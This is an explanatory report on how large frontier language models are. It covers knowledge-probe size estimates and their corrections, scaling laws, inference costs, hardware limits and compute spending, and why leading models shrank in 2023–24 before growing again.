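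Six models of increasing size determine the tiers. The smallest has half a billion parameters and the fifth, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion. The sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

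In the first version of the paper, a model gained a point for a correct answer and lost one for a wrong answer. It got nothing for admitting that it did not know, and half a point for naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail. The overall score A was the average of the seven tiers. Li plotted the scores of 89 open-weight models against their known sizes, which ranged from 135 million parameters to DeepSeek V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion, and fitted a line:

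A = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The logarithm means that every tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, 0.147, to the score. A model with a trillion parameters (N = 1,000) should score about 0.57. To estimate an unknown size, Li turned the formula round:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, was estimated to have 9.7 trillion parameters, which corresponds to a score of about 0.72. The estimate attracted a lot of attention online. The line fitted to the open-weight models accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in their scores. But the largest of those models was only a sixth of GPT-5.5's estimated size, so the estimate depended on the line continuing far beyond the data.

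### The replication

Two contributors to the forum LessWrong then reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems (Benjamin and Lawrence, 2026, *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*). The first involved negative scores. A small model that guesses a lot can score below zero on a hard tier, because it loses a point for each wrong answer. According to Li's paper, these scores were left negative, but the code raised them to zero.

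This adjustment raised the scores of small models far more than those of large ones. Without it, models with fewer than a billion parameters scored about −0.39 on average instead of 0.05, while those with more than 500 billion scored 0.51 instead of 0.57. Removing the adjustment also makes the line through the data nearly twice as steep. GPT-5.5 still scores higher than the open-weight models, but on the steeper line the same lead corresponds to a much smaller difference in size.

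The second problem was that 131 of the questions, or 9.4 percent, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists gave a name shared by more than one researcher in the field. One geography question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4.0 trillion to 1.1 trillion. The range that should contain GPT-5.5's true size 90 percent of the time ran from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The corrections had mixed results for models of known size. Kimi K2.5's estimate improved from three times its real size to about two thirds of it, while DeepSeek-V3's was close both before and after.

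Benjamin and Lawrence take the size of the drop as a sign that the method is unreliable for closed models, though they still think the idea behind it is sound. They do not claim that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters. One commenter questioned whether removing the adjustment was a correction, since the line then fitted the open-weight models less well, accounting for about 82 percent of the variation instead of 92.

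Li's reply on the forum makes it hard to settle that argument by comparing how well the lines fit. He recalculated GPT-5.5's size under different scoring rules and got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. When wrong answers lost half a point, for example, he got 8.3 trillion if he raised negative scores to zero and 3.1 trillion if he didn't. The two lines explained 92 and 88 percent of the variation, respectively, so both fitted the known models well even though their estimates differed by a factor of almost three. Li acknowledged that he should have reported a range. He had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days and posted it without review.

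### What a small change in the score does

One problem is that the formula turns small differences in score into large differences in estimated size. Changing 70 of 1,400 answers from "I don't know" to correct raises the score by 0.05. Under the first formula, a change of 0.05 multiplies or divides the estimated size by 10^(0.05 / 0.147), or about 2.2. The table applies the same change to GPT-5.5 under three versions of the fit.

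| Version of the fit | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Effect of 0.05 | With a score 0.05 lower | With a score 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 9.7 trillion | × or ÷ 2.2 | 4.4 trillion | 21 trillion |
| Negative scores left as they are | 1.9 trillion | × or ÷ 1.5 | 1.3 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| Revised paper | 4.7 trillion | × or ÷ 2.1 | 2.3 trillion | 9.7 trillion |

The second version looks the most stable, but this is slightly misleading because its scores are spread over a wider range, which makes 0.05 a smaller step. Individual models also lie further from its line, and its 90 percent range extends a factor of 5.7 above and below the estimate, compared with a factor of 3 for the first version.

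### The revised estimates

In the revised paper, Li no longer deducts points for wrong answers, so scores cannot be negative. He also removed 89 faulty questions and fitted the line to 93 open-weight models. Each tenfold increase in size now adds 0.159 to the score. To test the method, he left out each open-weight model in turn and estimated its size from the others. Half of the estimates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true size, and 86 percent within a factor of 3.

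For closed models, he now gives ranges:

| Model | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

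These ranges are probably still too narrow for the largest models, because only two of the models behind the line have more than about a trillion parameters. They also assume that closed models behave like open-weight ones, which fails for Claude Opus 4.8. Its estimate is about a quarter of the one for Claude Opus 4.5, but Li does not believe that the model shrank. Newer versions of Opus decline to answer more often, and a refusal now counts the same as a wrong answer, so a more cautious model looks smaller and its estimate is at best a lower limit.

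Letting a model reason before it answers can distort the result in the other direction. DeepSeek V4-Pro gained 17.3 percentage points with reasoning. Under the revised formula, that gain would correspond to a twelvefold increase in size, although the model's parameters were the same. It was the largest gain among 30 models tested both ways, and the average was 2.3 points.

The test has one advantage over price and speed, which is that it responds to total parameters. Li found that among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores, while active parameters accounted for only 41 percent. Benjamin and Lawrence think the first version of the paper exaggerated this difference, partly because most of the models have similar active counts, but they agree that total parameters are the better predictor.

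The test also provides a rough check on the 2024 decline. In the revised paper, GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent and GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent, which the formula converts to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. These estimates also suggest that GPT-4o was smaller, but by a factor of 1.6 rather than Erdil's eight or nine. The margins of error are wide enough to include Erdil's figure for GPT-4o and, just barely, the usual figure for GPT-4. Some of the discrepancy may come from training. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o on more text per parameter, the model would store more facts for its size, and the test would overestimate its parameter count.

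Evidence about more recent closed models is thinner. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 all scored between 68 and 72 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent, which corresponds to about four times the size of GPT-5.4. Li interprets this as a real increase in size. Comparing models from the same company removes some sources of error, but the Opus results show that a company can also change how readily its models answer between versions. The estimated range for GPT-5.5 starts at 1.5 trillion parameters, below the usual estimate for GPT-4, so even a large increase over GPT-5.4 would not prove that OpenAI's models are larger than they were in 2023.

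## Does more computing money produce larger models?

A bigger computing budget lets a developer train a larger model, but the developer may have better uses for the money. It can train a model of the same size on more text, run more experiments or serve more users, and having more users is a reason to make the model smaller. The rule of thumb for training compute leaves the choice open:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

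Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Ten times the compute could allow ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or a mixture such as five times the parameters and twice the tokens. Only active parameters enter the formula, so a developer can also make a mixture-of-experts model larger by adding experts, with hardly any extra training compute.

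### Dividing a training budget between size and text

Researchers look for the best division of compute between model size and training text by training many small models and extrapolating from them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. They found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the amount of compute. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about 5.4 times as large (10^0.73) but only about 1.9 times as much text. They advised training very large models on relatively little text and stopping well before the loss had finished falling.

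For two years, developers made language models larger while keeping the amount of training text roughly constant. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, while Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly less.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 instead of 0.73. With these exponents, ten times the compute calls for a model about three times as large (3.2 times with an exponent of 0.50) and about three times as much text. To test this, DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla,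 with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but only a quarter as many parameters (70 billion), on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests.

Some of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. A training program normally makes smaller adjustments as a run nears its planned end. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length, so a model measured partway through looked worse than it would have at the end of a run planned to be that short. Hoffmann and colleagues think this is partly why the result favoured larger models. Kaplan and colleagues also left the parameters that turn tokens into numbers out of their parameter counts, although these make up a large part of a very small model. Pearce and Song, cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*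 (2025), attribute the discrepancy to that omission.

The Chinchilla work had a mistake of its own. Its third method fits a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. The published constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed constants less accurate. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with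 the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* later varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its guidance still held.

For mixture-of-experts models, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also recommends increasing training text and active parameters together. Adding experts mostly lowers the loss by a constant factor, without making it fall faster as compute grows.

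These rules show how a developer can get the lowest loss from a training run, but they are a poor description of what has happened. GPT-3's training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's main training took about 31 times as much.

| | Size multiplied by, for 10 times the compute | Size multiplied by, for 31 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 5.4 | 12 |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.2 | 5.5 |
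| Chinchilla rule, refitted | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3 to V4-Pro, active parameters | | 0.28 |
| GPT-3 to V4-Pro, total parameters | | 9.1 |

V4-Pro has fewer than a third of GPT-3's active parameters, so all of the extra compute went into training on more text, 110 times as much as GPT-3 used. V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The Chinchilla scaling laws describe dense models, so the comparison is only approximate, but the gap is far too wide for this difference to explain all of it.

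### The cost of running the model

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules both ignore what happens after training. Each token that a finished model reads or writes takes about 2 × N FLOP. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add this to the training compute to get a lifetime total:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens served)

A smaller model needs more training text to reach the same loss, but it then costs less every time somebody uses it. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss formula shows how the two effects compare:

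L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.0815 and the text term is 0.0752, which gives a loss of 1.974. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size term to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the text term has to fall to 0.0530, which takes 3.65 trillion tokens, or 2.6 times as many. Training the smaller model therefore takes 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10²³, an extra 1.8 × 10²³. But the smaller model uses only 70 billion FLOP per token served, compared with 140 billion for the larger one, so it makes up for the extra training compute after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that handled 100 billion tokens a day would reach that point in 25 days.

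Without the correction to the constants, the half-size model would need only 1.8 times the text. It would then take less computing to train as well as to run, so there would be no trade-off.

Halving the model again is much harder:

| Parameters | Training tokens for the same loss | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens served before it beats the 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | |
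| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 24 trillion |
| 8.75 billion | No amount is enough | | |

Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size term alone is larger than the original model's size and text terms combined, so the smaller model could not match the original even with unlimited text. The 29 trillion tokens in the third row may also be too few, because that model would have almost 1,700 training tokens per parameter, far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues studied. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that the loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts.

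Calculations using the original Chinchilla constants also favour smaller models. For a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text lowers lifetime compute by 28 percent. The effect is much smaller with light use. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens served, the best choice has 6 billion parameters.

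Measuring costs in money instead of FLOP would probably strengthen the case for small models. Chips usually run at a smaller fraction of their full speed in inference than in training, so each inference operation costs more. If it cost twice as much as a training operation, the half-size model would pay for itself after about 1.3 trillion tokens.

Heavy use does not cancel the effect of a growing training budget, though. Let r be the number of tokens a model serves over its life for each token it trains on. Increasing N by 1 percent raises both training and running costs by 1 percent, while increasing D by 1 percent raises only the training cost. The cheapest model for a given loss is the one for which both changes give the same improvement per FLOP:

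αA/N^α = (1 + r/3) × βB/D^β

If r is zero, this is the Chinchilla rule. If r is 3, the best size is about 38 percent of the Chinchilla size for the same training compute. But if the number of tokens served grows only as fast as the training text, r stays the same, and the best size still grows roughly in proportion to the square root of training compute. Use keeps pushing size down only while it grows faster than the training text, as it did when chatbots suddenly became popular.

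A developer can also spend its running budget on several attempts at the same problem. If the budget for each problem is fixed, a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many attempts. If a large model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt and a small one has a 10 percent chance, ten attempts give the small model a 65 percent chance of at least one right answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out the best model size under a fixed budget per problem and found that the best models were far smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and trained on far more text.

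That result may not apply to frontier models. The 106 models tested all had fewer than a billion parameters, so the tasks had to be simple enough for them. The scoring also gave credit if any attempt was right, but users often need to know which attempt is right. Erdil expects larger models to gain more as the budget for inference grows, because small models may fail to follow long reasoning or miss patterns that harder problems depend on. If he is right, cheaper inference will eventually favour larger models.

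### Memory and the links between chips

Memory limits a model's total size, because the chips must hold every expert, not only the active ones. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The table compares this with the memory on some common Nvidia systems.

| System | Memory on the chips | Room for Kimi K3 (1.4 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100 chips | 0.64 terabytes | No |
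| Server with eight H200 chips | 1.13 terabytes | No |
| Server with eight B200 chips | 1.44 terabytes | Barely, with almost nothing to spare |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips | about 13.4 terabytes | Yes, using about a tenth |

The chips have to store both the model's parameters and intermediate results for every conversation in progress. An eight-chip B200 server could hold Kimi K3 but could serve hardly any users with it. V4-Pro, at about 0.8 terabytes, fits on eight H200s with some memory left over.

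A company can spread a model over several servers, but the links between them slow it down. In each layer, the system sends every token to the chips that hold the chosen experts and collects the results, and links between ordinary servers are much slower than those inside one. A rack-scale system connects all 72 of its chips with fast links, so they work almost like one large server. A company that buys such racks can run a model with several trillion parameters, even if no more of them are active than before.

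The same constraint applies during training. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied sparsity, the share of a model's parameters not used for each token. Sparsity has been rising in open-weight models, from 94.5 percent in DeepSeek-V3 to 96.9 percent in V4-Pro and about 98.2 percent in Kimi K3. The Amazon researchers trained models with up to 79 billion total parameters and fitted a formula for the loss. For a fixed amount of training compute, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity rose to 98.5 percent, the highest level the formula covers. A developer who considers only the number of operations therefore has no reason to stop adding experts.

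Accounting for what a real cluster can do gives a different result. Sarkar and colleagues calculated the best model for four servers of B200 chips running for five days. Very sparse models make the chips wait for memory and for one another, so the cluster completes fewer useful operations. Above 96 percent sparsity, it could not finish the planned training in time. The best model was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. For comparison, halving the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example raised the loss by 0.022 before any extra training text. The two formulas come from different data, but both measure loss in the same unit, so the difference is not trivial.

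The 96 percent limit applies to one small cluster, and more memory or faster links would change it. Such hardware improvements are probably the most direct way that spending makes models larger, but the training-compute formula does not account for them. The open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this explanation, since their total parameter counts grew much faster than their active parameter counts, but the match in timing does not prove that better hardware caused the growth.

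Customers' willingness to pay also limits model size. Erdil calculated that the hardware of late 2024 could run a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. That is 300 times what OpenAI then charged for GPT-4o. He thought the price was close to the cost of hiring a person to do the work.

### Where the computing goes

Developers spend most of their computing money on things other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare the R&D figure with the cost of final training runs, which are the runs that produced released models. They do the same for two Chinese developers that published their spending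 when they went public.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, for generating training text and for models the companies never released. MiniMax's share is higher partly because of its video model, Hailuo. Without Hailuo's training costs, the share would be about 12 percent.

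All of these figures are uncertain. OpenAI's totals come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations.

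More recent figures separate training from inference but do not show the share spent on final runs. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which calculated the inference figure from a reported profit margin. Inference was about 40 percent of Anthropic's computing costs that year, compared with about 26 percent of OpenAI's in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 budget.

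If final training runs take only a tenth of the research budget, a company could make one up to ten times larger without spending more, by giving up experiments. A tenfold increase would equal about 17 months of growth at the recent rate of five times a year. A company could also triple its budget without making its final runs any larger.

OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 in 2025 than it had used for GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception, since OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons. The first is that continuing the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would need at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, and probably more, for about three months, when OpenAI also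 needed them for customers and experiments. The second is that training an existing model to reason had become a much cheaper way to improve it. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment despite its large training run, and Josh You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

You still expected larger runs. He thought the first run of 10²⁷ FLOP would come in 2027, once the data centers then under construction were ready. Money spent on computing can therefore take a couple of years to affect training, which makes it harder to tell whether the spending causes larger runs.

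A developer also does not need a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The main training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have cost between about $12 million and $55 million if, as Denain and Wu assume, chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their full speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. This estimate leaves out DeepSeek's experiments and later rounds of training, and the company may have used other chips. Most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI.

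### The preference for scale

Some critics think researchers and investors favour large models for reasons beyond performance. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, trace the preference to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 whose creators expected better results simply from faster chips and more data. They argue that the preference now reinforces itself. A few benchmarks determine which work counts as the best, and researchers usually beat them by scaling up. Doing so brings papers, jobs and funding. Reviewers also ask for experiments on large models, which few universities can pay for, so researchers come to depend on the companies that can. Journalists, investors and lawmakers tend to assume that larger systems are more powerful, which brings in more money for large systems.

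Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale sometimes helps but argue that it gets too much credit. They show performance levelling off as models grow or train for longer on six kinds of task, including finding organs in medical images and recognising objects. They also cite a comparison of language models in which models of similar size differed in performance as much as models of different sizes. One study found that a simple statistical method predicted outcomes after epilepsy surgery as well as deep learning did.

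The years from 2020 to 2022 support part of the argument that fashion drove model size. Developers built models with hundreds of billions of parameters and trained them all on about the same amount of text. The Chinchilla paper showed that these models were much larger than they needed to be for the compute used to train them. Developers were following a published result that turned out to be wrong, so fashion need not have been the main reason. But researchers expected bigger models to be better, which gave them little reason to question that result.

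The fall in model size in 2023 and 2024 is harder to reconcile with the argument. Investment was rising quickly, reputations still depended on benchmarks, and investors were as enthusiastic as ever. If those pressures controlled the number of parameters, leading models should have kept growing. Varoquaux and colleagues write that the size of large models was doubling every five months, or growing about fivefold each year, but leading language models were shrinking at the time.

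Training compute did keep growing, so the preference may be for scale in general, including data and computing power, but that explanation no longer supports the claim about model size. It also suggests that the cost of serving millions of people outweighs the preference for larger models. A university researcher who trains a large model for a paper may run it a few thousand times, whereas a company pays for every extra parameter each time a customer asks a question. Research norms may therefore influence which models researchers study more than which ones companies sell.

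### Whether spending is the cause

The evidence supports the limited causal claim that more money raises the largest model size a developer can afford to train and run. It does not show that more spending makes released models larger. The best causal evidence comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who varied model size at each of nine fixed amounts of compute. They found that the size with the lowest loss rises with the training budget. Their experiments covered models with up to 16 billion parameters, and the result applies to a developer who cares only about loss and training cost.

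Commercial developers can use extra compute to train on more text or to build larger models, and Meta did both within about a year. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had versions with 70 billion parameters, but the training text grew from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, so compute rose 7.5-fold with no change in size. A few months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which had nearly six times as many parameters and was trained on about the same amount of text.

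Nobody has tested whether more money produces larger models by giving similar developers different budgets and comparing the models they built. Plans for larger models may also increase spending, since a company that has decided to train one will order more chips.

A sudden rise in demand can increase spending and shrink models at the same time, which makes the comparison harder still. When many more people start using a product, the company needs more chips to serve them, so its spending rises. Heavier use also makes each parameter cost more over the model's life, so the best model size falls.

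## Why did leading models shrink in 2023 and 2024, and did forecasters see what came next?

Demand for chatbots jumped in this way after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and leading models shrank soon afterwards. In December 2024, Erdil listed demand as one cause, along with distillation, the change from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling rule, test-time compute, and synthetic data (training text written by a model). Only the change of scaling rule was necessarily a one-time effect. The other causes still favour smaller models, but sizes have been rising again since 2025.

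### Demand and distillation

Until GPT-4, developers mostly chose a model's size to get the most ability out of a training budget. Then far more people used the models than the companies had expected, which made smaller, overtrained models cheaper overall. Models could shrink again if use grew faster than the amount of training text, but Erdil doubted that spending on inference would soon grow as fast as it had after GPT-4. A sudden spread of agents that work all day might cause such growth.

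Distillation let developers shrink a model without losing as much ability. In the simplest version, a large model writes a set of good examples and the small model trains on them in the ordinary way. In another version, the small model learns from the probabilities that the large one gives to every possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". With invented figures, the small model might have these targets:

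| Next word | Small model now | Target from ordinary text | Target from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Sydney | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| Melbourne | 20% | 0% | 2% |

Training adjusts each word's score in proportion to the gap between the small model's probability for that word and the target. Training on ordinary text lowers the scores for Sydney and Melbourne equally, since both gaps are 20 points. When the large model's probabilities are the target, the gaps are 12 points for Sydney and 18 for Melbourne, so each token carries more information and the small model also learns that Sydney is the more natural mistake.

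Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. A company can do this with every generation, but each time it needs a larger model to distill from. Distillation therefore reduces the size of the model a company sells, but not of the largest model it trains. If the company never releases the larger model, outsiders see model sizes fall even though the company's largest model has not shrunk.

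### The change of scaling rule

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters then takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP, so the best size for C FLOP is √(C/120) parameters. For GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, that gives about 52 billion parameters, less than a third of the 175 billion OpenAI used.

The same formula shows why the effect could not last. A Chinchilla-style model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, needs about 12 times GPT-3's training compute. With training compute growing fivefold each year, developers would return to that size in about 18 months, and they could switch to the Chinchilla rule only once.

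It is unclear how much of the drop in size from GPT-4 to GPT-4o came from the new rule. Hoffmann and colleagues published their results in 2022, before GPT-4 came out, so OpenAI may already have taken them into account when designing GPT-4.

### Reasoning and synthetic data

Developers used to consider a model fast enough if it wrote about as fast as people read. Test-time compute raised that standard, because the model also has to write reasoning that the user may never see. On an H200 chip, a model with 100 billion active parameters can write at most 48 tokens a second. If it writes ten reasoning tokens for every visible one, the user sees at most about four tokens a second. A model with half as many active parameters could show almost nine.

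However, in a September 2025 article on GPT-5, Epoch AI dates the training methods behind reasoning models to around September 2024, after GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out in May and June of that year. Unless their developers were planning ahead, test-time compute explains the small models of 2025 better than those of 2024.

Longer reasoning still gives developers a reason to keep models small, but chips with faster memory weaken that incentive by letting a larger model generate text at the same speed. The incentive also applies mainly to active parameters, so it has not stopped open-weight developers from raising total parameter counts.

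Synthetic data gives developers another way to use computing power without enlarging the model. If a model with a trillion active parameters generates training text for one with 100 billion, generating each token takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP and training the smaller model on it takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The total is more than four times the computation needed for training alone. Erdil compares this to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from games it had played against itself.

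Developers can keep using synthetic data as long as the new text is better than what they already have. In late 2024, some companies had not fully adopted synthetic data or test-time compute, so both could still have pushed model sizes down. But Erdil expected very small models to run into limits however good their data was.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI went back to a large model in February 2025 with GPT-4.5. It has not published the model's size, but Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, treats the price as a sign of it. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times as much as GPT-4o. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one had enough computing power.

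GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It did at least as well as the trend across Meta's Llama 3 models predicted, according to the blogger tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, although many people found it disappointing and concluded that scaling had stopped working. The trend is based on the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so differences in training methods should be small, and their scores show roughly how performance rises with pretraining compute.

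This check extrapolates from one company's models to another's, so it is only suggestive. If it is right, the extra compute did improve GPT-4.5, but the model disappointed people because methods that needed less compute had improved faster.

OpenAI used those cheaper methods for GPT-5, released that August. Epoch AI thinks the company very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, by doing more post-training on a smaller model. New reasoning methods had made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using the new methods spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, and matches a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with older methods. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between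 benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a larger model take more time and computing power, and good post-training data takes time to collect. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, which gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. The lower cost of running a smaller model may also have mattered, though Epoch AI is unsure how much, since OpenAI could have distilled a larger model instead.

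Total spending on computing can rise even when the final training run is smaller. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing budget for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

Developers could not keep saving compute this way for long either. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, so it would match pretraining compute in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training further would take about as much compute as scaling up the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

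### The shortage of chips

OpenAI also lacked the chips for a much larger run. Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would tie up at least 200,000 of its roughly 500,000 chips for three months. His figure is probably low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, it would complete about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the run would take about 320,000 H100s. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44 percent of its computing power for inference, which would have left around 280,000 chips for all training and experiments.

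Repeating the hundredfold increase between earlier GPT generations would have taken even more. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates from leaked data that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as powerful as an A100, so a run a hundred times larger would take about 800,000 H100s for the same length of time. A hundredfold increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, and even one every three years would require it to grow almost fivefold each year.

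*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forum post written before GPT-5's release, predicted that land-use rules, energy supply and construction time would slow the growth in chips. The post was right about the physical limits, but its predicted slowdown was one generation too late, because OpenAI's training compute had already fallen with GPT-5.

### The return to larger models

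Models with published sizes are clearly growing again. Before Kimi K3 passed GPT-4's estimated size in July 2026, the largest were two Chinese models with 1.6 trillion parameters each: V4-Pro from DeepSeek and LongCat-2.0 from the delivery company Meituan. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion, and links the race to demand for systems that can do complex work on their own. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, notes that Chinese companies kept competing on price as their models grew. They could do both because their models use few parameters for each token.

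Size estimates for American models rely more on guesswork. In July 2026, Elon Musk said that xAI was finishing the first stage of training a model with 2 trillion parameters. *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026), a Russian news report, also cites the researcher Min Choi, who puts the company's existing Grok 4.5 at about 1.5 trillion. Stanford HAI's figures imply 2.9 trillion for the older Grok 4. If all three numbers are right, xAI's leading model shrank by almost half in 2026 and then began to grow again.

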